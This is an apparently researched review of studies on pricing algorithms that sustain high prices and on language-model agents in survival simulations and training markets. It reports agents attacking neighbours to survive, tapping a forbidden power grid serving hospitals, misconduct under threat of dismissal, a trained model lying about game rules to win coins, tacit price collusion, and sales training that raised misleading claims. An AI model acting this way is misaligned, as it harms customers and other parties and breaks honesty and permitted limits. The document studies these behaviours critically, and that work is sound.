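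The likely cause of the high prices is the rule that turns a seller's choice into a price. Each seller picks one of seven adjustments a, from −2 to +2, and its new price is ln(1 + e^(p + a)), where p is the old price. The researchers chose this formula to keep prices from going below zero. But a seller at 1.50 that chooses no change ends up at 1.70, and one that chooses the moderate cut of 0.14 ends up at 1.59. Only the largest cut lowers the price, to 0.47, which is well below the cost of 1. The researchers knew that the formula could push prices up, so they reset prices to between 0.5 and 1.5 at the start of every 365-step episode, but this does not remove the drift within an episode. If their program follows the printed formula, the study provides little evidence about whether deep-learning sellers learn to collude.

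Nearly all of this work matches sellers that use the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues leave open what happens when sellers use different ones, and suggest that programs of the same type may coordinate more easily. Coordination collapsed when sellers swapped partners, even though their algorithms were identical and only their histories differed, which suggests that mixing algorithms would make it harder still. But rival firms often buy their pricing software from the same supplier, so their algorithms may be similar.

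### German petrol stations

Pricing algorithms are hard to study in real markets because firms do not disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, got around this problem in Germany, where petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities in real time. They had the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, and algorithmic pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

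For each station, they looked for the week of sharpest change in each of three measures: how often it changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the middle of 2017.

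Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether a particular station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. A head office can subsidize the software or train staff to use it, and its decision should not depend on conditions at any one station.

Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale price, by about 9 per cent on average. The average conceals large differences:

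| Stations in the postcode | Who adopted | Change in mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) |

Margins did not rise at adopting stations without local competitors, or in markets where only one of two stations had adopted the software. This suggests that margins rose because competition between the two algorithms weakened, since better demand prediction should have helped stations without competitors too. Frick, citing a later version of the study, puts the increase at almost a third, so its exact size is less certain than the pattern. Where both stations had adopted, customers paid about 4 cents more per litre, or 2 euros more for a 50-litre tank.

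Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues see this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to compete. But a year has only 8,760 hours, far fewer than the 50,000 periods that Frick's faster sellers needed, so the stations' algorithms probably did not learn from scratch as the simulated sellers did. Software trained beforehand, hand-written rules or managers learning to use the new tools could also cause a delay.

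After both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but their responses to price rises showed no comparable change. This is closer to a real deterrent than the behaviour the audit found in Q-learners, which reacted to rises and cuts alike. It would also be easy to program by hand, and the data can't show whether an algorithm discovered it or a person chose it. Assad and colleagues state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies involved.

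Other field studies also find higher prices, but through different mechanisms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarizes work by Brown and MacKay on online pharmacies that change their prices at different speeds. They found that one firm's faster technology can raise all sellers' prices. This can happen without collusion, because a slower firm gains little by cutting its price if it expects the faster one to match the cut immediately. In the German results, by contrast, a single adopter made no difference. On Amazon, Musolff found that repricing software avoids competition by raising prices at regular intervals, and researchers have also linked algorithmic pricing to higher rents.

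### When people choose whether to delegate

In most simulations the researchers have every seller use an algorithm, but real firms can choose whether to use one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave 300 people in German laboratories a similar choice. Each person ran a firm with one competitor. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and 60 computerized customers each bought from the cheaper firm as long as its price was no higher than 4. Each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and participants played five games, usually against a different opponent each time.

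A third of the participants set their own prices. Another third could let an algorithm set all their prices in a game, and the remaining third could ask it for recommendations, which they were free to ignore. The algorithm was a Q-learner that had finished training in simulation. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise.

Undercutting this algorithm doesn't pay. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 a round. A firm that charges 3 takes all 60 customers and earns 180, but the algorithm then charges 1. If the firm also charges 1, it earns 30, and the algorithm goes back to 4 in the next round. Over the two rounds, the firm earns 210 instead of 240. Like the audit's sellers, the algorithm reacts to price rises as well as cuts, answering a price of 5 with a price of 1, yet it still deters a patient opponent from undercutting. A seller's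 response may therefore have a deterrent effect even if the seller also reacts to price rises.

Two algorithms always kept the price at 4, but only 45 to 86 per cent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game. Adoption was higher when participants could overrule it, and it declined with experience. In the last game, the average market price was 3.1 among people who had no algorithm, 2.7 where they could delegate fully, and 2.2 where the algorithm only gave advice.

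Part of the reason is that participants undercut the algorithm even though it cost them money. Prices also return to the high level only after the cheater and the algorithm both charge 1 in the same round. A participant who charges 2 instead sells nothing and gets another round of low prices. The experiment is a useful check on simulations that assume every firm uses an algorithm, but it lasted one session, and the participants had little at stake compared with a company. A firm that can watch its margins for a year might learn that it earns more by not undercutting the algorithm.

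### A truce that customers pay for

Profit was the only reward for both the undercutting firms in the simulated economy and the sellers in this section. Whether sellers undercut each other depended on how many rivals they had, whether they could see and respond to each other's prices, how patient they were, and how they had learned. A profit target alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will start a price war or keep prices high, and a business that sets one may not know in advance which will happen.

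Customers are worse off when sellers keep prices high. In the two-seller simulation, a price of 1.78 is 21 per cent above the competitive price, and according to the demand formula, customers buy about 12 per cent fewer units at that price.

Because neither seller in the 2020 model can go bankrupt, the model leaves out the strongest reason to break the truce, which is to drive the competitor out of the market, as predatory pricing is meant to do. By the same demand formula, a seller alone in the market would earn about 0.55 per period, compared with 0.32 in the truce. None of these simulations let a seller learn whether that gain was worth a price war.

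## Language-model agents competing for energy in a survival simulation

In the pricing experiments, a seller could not eliminate its competitor. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a small world where an agent can kill a neighbour and take its energy. Each agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation and responds. Its weights are fixed and it receives no reward, so it cannot learn from its gains as the pricing algorithms did.

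### Energy, death and the list of actions

The design follows Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple rule-following agents compete for food on a grid. Here the grid is 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce a child. It gains 50 units by stepping onto a food source, and food grows back over time. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages to their neighbours, give them energy or attack them, and an agent that kills a neighbour takes its energy.

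At each step, the program gives the model its energy level, its notes from the last three steps and a description of what is nearby. The model replies with its thoughts, an action, an optional message and new notes. The instructions explain the rules but set no goal, such as surviving or outlasting the other agents. The researchers used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024 or 2025.

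### Conduct when food was plentiful

In a first test with sharing and attacking switched off, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. Most had a child soon after they had enough energy to do so. Others built up much larger reserves first. Like the farmers in Fruit Market, they were saving rather than hoarding.

The researchers then restored sharing and attacking, capped the population at 60 and ran the world for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1 mini agents kept trying to reproduce and shared little. Only the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked, and they did so while food was still available.

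### Two agents, 20 units each and no food

For the main test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and removed all food. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps. If it kills its neighbour at once, it inherits the neighbour's energy and lasts about 40 steps before dying. The pair has 40 units in total and each living agent uses at least one per step, so an attack lengthens one agent's life only by shortening the other's. Outliving the neighbour would matter only if help arrived later, and the rules include none.

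GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

These percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only six trials per model and wording. The paper does not state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the other figures also fit six trials. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shared in 16.7 per cent of trials, with an average of 0.333 gifts per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. One trial with two gifts and five with none gives those numbers. Twelve trials could produce the same percentage but not the same standard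 deviation. The table converts the percentages into trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
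| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's discussion of Gemini 2.5 Flash has its attacks disappearing under the default wording, which contradicts its own results table.)

With so few trials, chance could explain much of the results. If the game sentence made no difference to GPT-4o and its six attacks fell at random among the twelve trials, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. A model that attacks in 30 per cent of trials would make no attacks in six trials about 12 per cent of the time, so six trials without an attack do not prove that a model never attacks.

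### Is it a survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing has embedded survival-oriented habits in the models. Their evidence is that some agents killed to prolong their own existence even though no instruction mentioned survival. The agents' messages fit this reading; one wrote to its neighbour, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings."

But the instructions strongly suggested this behaviour. They listed attacking and killing other agents "to get their energy" among the available actions, and the reply form had a line for naming a target at every step. The researchers got similar results with milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, but they did not test whether agents would try to kill without being offered the option. The apple-gathering game had the same limitation, since its beam was also a built-in action. The program also told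 each agent its age in "steps survived", listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A model trained to continue human text could easily continue this as a story about a creature trying to stay alive.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in attacks with the game sentence as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression had been a survival response rather than game-playing. But the energy, the deaths and the available actions were the same under both wordings, and an instinct would presumably be less sensitive to a label. GPT-4o may instead respond to the kind of situation the text describes and treat a game as calling for fair play. If the model does attack more when the stakes seem real, that is a concern for real deployments, but six trials per wording are too few to determine which explanation is right.

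A second experiment is evidence against a single survival instinct behind the agents' behaviour. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps, and in one version the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4o complied in every trial on the safe route but in only a third of trials with poison, which the researchers interpret as self-preservation overriding a task. An agent may also refuse because it expects to die before it can deliver the treasure. The stronger objection is that the two tests rank the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half of the trials but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but refused the poison in two thirds of trials. If one drive to survive caused both the attacks and the refusals, the models that killed to live longer should also have refused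 the poison most often.

The researchers count producing offspring and giving energy to others as survival-oriented behaviour, so they can still say that every model showed some. Because their definition covers both killing a neighbour and feeding it, this claim is very hard to disprove. Their suggestion that larger models are more aggressive also fits the results poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

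The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models have a measurable tendency towards self-preservation. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that works for a company and faces dismissal if the losses continue. The agent did its tasks properly under normal conditions but engaged in misconduct under this threat. The study links such misconduct to a self-preservation trait that researchers can represent as a direction in the model's internal activity, and proposes using it to detect and prevent misconduct. This would place the cause in the model, although the threat of dismissal came from the scenario.

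### How much one sentence can change

Experiments with far larger samples confirm that agents' behavior under scarcity depends on wording. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery. Each needs 7 fish per round, and whatever they leave in the lake doubles by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, so the agents can catch 28 fish per round without shrinking the stock, which is enough to feed only four of them. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and a law can expel a member.

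Rehm kept one expulsion law fixed and changed only a note on the ballot. Eight models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal on 34 per cent of ballots without a note. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note telling agents to act in their own interest reduced it to 2.5 per cent. Each figure is based on 80 ballots. When food was plentiful, the notes made little difference. Rehm concludes that there is almost no stable disposition to discover.

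Votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law's effects. In a separate test, agents approved an expulsion law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, but 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw the deferred version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had noticed it. Agents may therefore pass a rule that excludes someone later even when they would reject an immediate attack on a named rival.

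Role prompts can have a similar effect. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes an agent whose prompt stressed its own survival and reproduction but did not call for violence. Under scarcity, it decided that another agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly. A coalition of other agents eventually killed the attacker. This is one case from one simulation, but it shows that a model prompted only to be selfish can become aggressive.

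### Scarcity without learning

Scarcity made the apple-gathering agents more aggressive by changing what they learned over millions of steps, and agents trained with plenty of food mostly never learned to attack. The two-agent test involves no training, and an agent that stands still dies after about 20 steps, so scarcity can only have drawn out behaviour that the model could already produce. Good behaviour in a prosperous simulation is therefore weak reassurance about a frozen model, which may act quite differently once it runs short.

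*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that such conduct comes from earlier training. It uses its own version of Sugarscape, in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice and must trade with neighbours to get enough of each. Agents agree on a trade and then choose whether to honour it. The study compared two populations that both used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and received the same instructions to exploit others. They differed only in their weights, because one had extra training on cooperative arguments from a different game. Agents with the extra training completed 91.5 per cent of trades, against 21.6 per cent for the unmodified ones, and 85 per cent of them lived to old age rather than starving, compared with 13 per cent.

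The link between scarcity and aggression is less regular than the two-agent test implies. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a survival game and varied how much food each used per turn. The agents attacked 76 and 85 times in two runs where they used the least food, and 19 times in the one run where they used the most. That run lasted 20 turns instead of 60 because the agents starved. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12 or 13 per cent to 9 per cent. Most settings had only one run, so the evidence is thin, but a Claude model did attack other agents, which neither Claude model did in the two-agent test.

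In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 models in groups of four identical agents, this time with survival as the stated goal. Agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid that, according to the instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. Scarcity substantially increased use of the grid in nearly half of the models, and some models tapped it even when they had enough power to survive without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Agents transferred almost no power to each other in any of the models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had given energy away in five of six trials in the two-agent test. Here, agents had to meet at a particular table before they could share, and that extra step may have been enough to prevent transfers.

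### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all the models that Masumori and Ikegami tested, and nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the two-agent test with 2026 models. The closest equivalent is Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a simulated society in which agents must take certain actions to gain energy. The company gave each of four worlds a different model and mixed several models in a fifth. Its figures come from one representative run of up to 15 days.

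| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Whole population alive after 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Reached day 15, with crimes still rising |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | World ended after about four days |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | World ended after seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |

The Claude row comes from Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society*. The totals include everything the simulation counted as a crime, so they do not measure how often agents killed for energy. The GPT-5 mini world fits the idea of a universal survival instinct least well, because its agents forgot to prioritize their own survival, according to Fortune (2026).

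Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, found little aggression among five small open models that spent energy on every word they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. Agents could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in total, and only when the instructions told each agent to maximize its own energy. This is weak evidence of restraint because sabotage earned the saboteur nothing, whereas the attackers in the two-agent test took their victim's energy.

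The stated objective had a much larger effect on generosity. Agents told to maximize their own energy never donated any in the main experiment. When the objective was to maximize the group's total, 29 per cent of Gemma 4 E4B's actions were donations, and it ran out of energy in two of five runs. Nearly all the donated energy went to two larger models. Both used more energy than they earned, so the donations kept them active without increasing the group's total.

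### Cooperation in games without weapons

Language models can also hold back from competing when no agent can be removed. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran agents based on Google's Gemini Pro in two textbook games. In the quantity-setting game, each firm chooses how much to produce. With the numbers from one run, each unit in effect earns 15 minus total output. Two firms that produce 5 each earn 25 apiece, and neither can gain by changing only its own output. If both cut back to 3.75, they earn about 28 each, but either could then earn about 32 by raising its output to 5.625, leaving its rival with about 21.

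Both agents began with an output of 5. One reduced its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. When the researchers forced one agent to overproduce, the other raised its output, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut back. Cooperation lapsed in the last two of the ten rounds. An agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and made the most profitable reply to its rival in the tenth, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

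The instructions strongly affected these results. Agents told to maximize only their current-round profit played the competitive outcome. In the other game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, they were told that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and were advised to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish rivals that exploited them. The agents cooperated by lowering their bids from 0.5 towards 0.1, which raises each agent's profit from 0.5 to 0.9. This shows that the model can carry out a cooperative plan, but gives little evidence about whether it would form one. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of everyone's actions.

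If the quantity-setting agents are rival firms, their cooperation is a form of collusion. When each cuts output from 5 to 3.75, the market price rises from 5 to 7.5, so customers pay 50% more per unit. These agents reached high prices in five rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms did so through long training.

### Seed agents and shared stocks

Hsing and colleagues also asked whether a few cooperative agents, which they call seeds, could change the behaviour of others. In a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where five teammates argue and then vote, one seed among four unmodified agents raised cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When the seed could vote but not argue, cooperation was only 38 per cent, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

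Seeds were much less effective in Sugarscape, where agents meet in pairs. With only neutral agents, 75 per cent starved, and they completed about 35 per cent of their trades. Making 20 or 40 per cent of the population seeds did not improve trade among the neutral agents overall. When half were seeds, the completion rate was 38 per cent overall, though late in the game it reached 55 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without seeds. Agents in this Sugarscape can cheat a partner or refuse to trade, but they cannot attack each other for sugar, so the study does not show that seeds would prevent violence. Conversely, one agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation in a group of Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

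Groups of language models often fail to preserve a shared resource that can run out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes earlier work with a simulated fishery, in which most groups failed to preserve the resource, and other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. The eight models in the orchard experiment described earlier also failed. In Rehm's fishery, only about half of the groups without laws avoided starvation, even when the lake could feed everyone.

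Under fatal scarcity, the share of groups that avoided starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent when agents could reason at greater length, and rose by the same amount when the group instead had a reserve of 100 units. All eleven successful groups with longer reasoning expelled members. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, and proposals to expel anyone almost disappeared. The reserve could cover a shortfall of 7 fish per round for 14 rounds, longer than the 12-round game, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute it. Most groups still failed, and they overfished about as much with the reserve as without it.

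## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in markets

The language models in the survival simulations had fixed weights. A business that trained its model using the model's earnings as the reward would bring back the mechanism behind the 2017 results. But a language model starts with habits from its earlier training rather than by acting at random, and these habits influence which actions it tries.

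### Ordinary training in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models in three two-player games to see whether those habits protect them from greed. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model play the same game several times from the same starting point. Each answer's credit is the reward that followed it minus the group's average, and training makes answers with positive credit more likely. If every game in a group goes the same way, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

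In Trust-and-Split, the most complex of the three games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange one message each, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

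If both players are honest and leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, that player gets 100 points and the other gets none, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for ten coins, each gets five, worth either 50 or 5 points, and the average falls to 27.5. A greedy player facing an honest one averages 52.5 and leaves the honest one with 25. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma with small temptations. Being greedy gains a player 2.5 points against an honest opponent (greed) and 2.5 against a greedy one (fear), but when both are greedy, each averages 22.5 points less than when both are honest.

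The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own points. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the untrained models earned more than two constant defectors would, and training removed this advantage. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands and then asked for every coin.

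Deception appeared when the opponent was a different model. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained against a frozen, much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to gain at its opponent's expense. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock and that its opponent should therefore ask for fewer coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Training did not reward lying itself, but lies brought in more coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended in similar exploitation.

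### Two changes that prevent greed

The simplest remedy is to reward both players for their combined points. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6.

Piche and colleagues prefer a method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps each agent's own reward but changes the credit for an action to

A₁ + βγ · H · A₂

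A₁ is how much better than average the agent did after the action, A₂ is the same quantity for its opponent, and H is a running total of the agent's earlier A₁ values, with older ones counting less. The constant β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose an action loses the agent 1 point and gains its opponent 4, with βγ equal to 1. If the agent has been doing well and H is 2, the credit is −1 + 8 = 7, and the agent learns to be generous. If it has been doing badly and H is −2, the credit is −1 − 8 = −9, and it learns to hold back. The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

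These agents averaged 41.6 points in Trust-and-Split when they played each other, and they lost narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. When the researchers trained a new agent to do as well as it could against a frozen copy of one of these agents, it learned to cooperate. Training against older copies of themselves also helped sustain cooperation, at least in a version of the splitting game without messages, where agents that trained only against their latest copies became greedy again.

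The method is not reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and the same settings led another model, Olmo3 7B, to give garbled answers. Training also requires the opponent's rewards, which competing firms would be unlikely to share. Cooperation is also a problem if the two players are sellers, because a seller that cooperates until its rival cuts prices helps keep prices high.

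### What a pricing agent learns from its rival

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put language models in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Their main agent is Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. It reads a plain description of the market and the last eight periods, then replies with a price. The training algorithm, GRPO, credits each price with its immediate profit plus the agent's later profits in the 16-period game, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. In comparison runs, the discount factor is 0, so only immediate profit counts.

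Tran and Yu test for punishment by forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, but in a copy of a running market. One seller in the copy charges 10 per cent less for one period. The copy and the original use the same random draws, so any later difference between them comes from the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full. A rival that only maximized its current profit would lower its price by 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu count a high price as enforced if the rival lowers its price by more than this and the cut loses money overall.

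The table shows how each agent behaved after training when paired with a copy of itself. Each row describes the first training run of its kind, except that the last column of the cheating-rival row covers all nine runs.

| Rival during training | Later profit counts | Price | Copy's response to a cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Yes | 1.50 | None | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 2.00 | None | Yes |
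| Tit-for-tat | No | About 1.5 | Almost none | No |
| Cheater | Yes | 2.00 | Matches it in full | No in four of nine runs |
| Cheater | No | About 1.5 | Almost none | No |

Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to charge their cost plus 0.50 almost every time, and they ignored what the other seller did. When the researchers multiplied all prices and costs by ten, the agents still added 0.50, although the competitive margin was now 4.73, and their profit fell to 11 per cent of the competitive level.

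In the trading game, trained agents learned to order exactly the value printed in their instructions, which can look like collusion. Two traders know the true value of an asset, and their orders push its price towards that value, so both earn more if both limit their orders. In a market of twice the standard depth, competing traders would order about 1.41 units for each unit of value, and members of a cartel about 1.06. Trained agents ordered 1.00 and earned about as much as a cartel would, but a trained agent alone in the market also ordered 1.00. In the standard market, where competitors would order 0.71, ordering 1.00 is very aggressive.

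The tit-for-tat rival opens at the monopoly price and then charges whatever the agent charged in the previous period. Against it, agents that valued later profit kept charging the monopoly price, while short-sighted ones undercut until prices reached the competitive level. Under the demand formula given earlier for this market, each seller earns 0.337 per period if both charge 1.93. An agent that drops to 1.67 earns 0.413, a gain of 0.076. In the next period the rival charges 1.67, and if the agent goes back to 1.93, it earns only 0.203, a loss of 0.135. The loss outweighs the gain even when discounted by 0.9, but an agent with a discount factor of 0 counts only the gain.

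These patient agents learned not to cut their prices, but they did not learn to punish a rival's price cut. When an agent trained against tit-for-tat played against a copy of itself, both charged 2.00 in every period, and neither reacted when the other cut its price. A seller that dropped to 1.80 raised its profit for that period from 0.333 to 0.421 and lost nothing in later periods. The tit-for-tat rival had never cut its price first, so the agent had no chance to learn a response. This happened in all three training runs, but not with a slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose copies undercut each other by a few cents at a time until both prices were below the competitive level.

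### A rival that cheats

The third training rival charges the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercuts by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. Agents trained against it learned to copy its last price. Copying is quickly profitable because a seller that matches the low price wins back some customers, and the rival soon returns to the monopoly price anyway.

When paired with themselves, the copies usually charged the same price as the agents trained against tit-for-tat, 2.00, and earned the same profit. A difference appeared only after the forced price cut, which these copies matched in full. They also followed price rises, but Tran and Yu count any response that makes cheating unprofitable as enforcement, whatever rule produces it.

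By that standard the enforcement was weak. If two sellers at 2.00 match each other's last price and one drops to 1.80, the low price passes back and forth between them. The seller that cut its price earns 0.088 more in one period and 0.097 less in the next, and is slightly ahead after nine periods because the gain comes first. The cut loses money only if both prices stay down for a while, which happened clearly enough in four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the other seller matched them. In two other runs, the sellers started a price war by undercutting each other. With so few runs, the true share that enforce high prices could be between 14 and 79 per cent.

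### A price war the models seldom tried

The cheating rival stops cheating for ten periods if the agent answers a price cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the cut price and the competitive price. No language model learned to exploit this without help. Such a price war costs 27 per cent of one period's competitive profit, but over a whole game, an agent that fought after every cut would earn about 5 per cent more than one that matched the cuts.

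In each of the nine runs, the agents responded to a price cut about 40,000 times, but only 5 to 23 of those responses set a price low enough to start a price war. An agent in the 2017 games took at least one step in ten at random, so it fired its beam thousands of times regardless of what it had learned. A language model explores only among answers it is already likely to write, and GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that never comes up.

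To check this explanation, Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war and gave the model credit as if it had chosen the answer itself. All four models trained this way learned to respond to price cuts with price wars, doing so in 30 to 58 per cent of their own answers to a cut. Three of the four did so mainly in situations like those in the forced examples, such as early in a game or after a cut from the monopoly price. Table-based Q-learners, which tried every price, learned this response without forced examples in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed three million periods, about thirty times the language models' experience. When their training was closer in length to that of the language models, they learned it in one of 50 runs.

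It is unclear how far this restraint extends to larger models. Before any training, four bigger Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, started a price war only twice in 31,543 answers, so size alone did not make them more likely to start one. But they had not been trained on anything resembling a business. The wording of a prompt can also easily lead a model to prices that it does not find by random trial. With the line "Reference price: 1.34" added to its instructions, a price low enough for a war, untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly that price in about half of its games. It did so before seeing any rival's price, so it was copying the number rather than trying to undercut a rival.

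Of nine other pricing agents that received instructions but no market training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched the cuts in full, and its sellers reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Smaller open models did so in up to 16 per cent but never retaliated, so what an agent writes about its strategy is poor evidence of what it will do.

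### Training on customers' approval

Sellers also compete through what they tell customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with its own biography, chose between them. One version of the training taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. A second version also taught it to predict the customers' comments. Both versions make successful answers more likely, though neither is GRPO.

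The measure of success was how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to one from the same model before training, so 50 per cent would be a tie. GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

| Model | Training | Share of choices won | Misleading pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | n/a | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
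| Llama | None | n/a | 2.28% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they succeed in a market. Their abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the Llama training. The version that won 56.3 per cent of customers' choices increased misleading pitches by only 5.7 per cent. The Qwen model had the largest relative rise in misleading pitches and gained almost no customers, so customers in the sales task were rewarding something else more than deception.

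The 14 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms, at about three extra misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. GPT-4o checked every set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the untrained Llama model had 26 misleading pitches, the same as the trained one. The average rose mostly because the other check of the untrained model found only 18.

The evidence is stronger for social media. After training with comments, the share of Qwen's posts containing false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent; one post, for example, gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78. Llama's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. In the election task, both models made false claims more often after training. The models had been instructed to stay truthful throughout.

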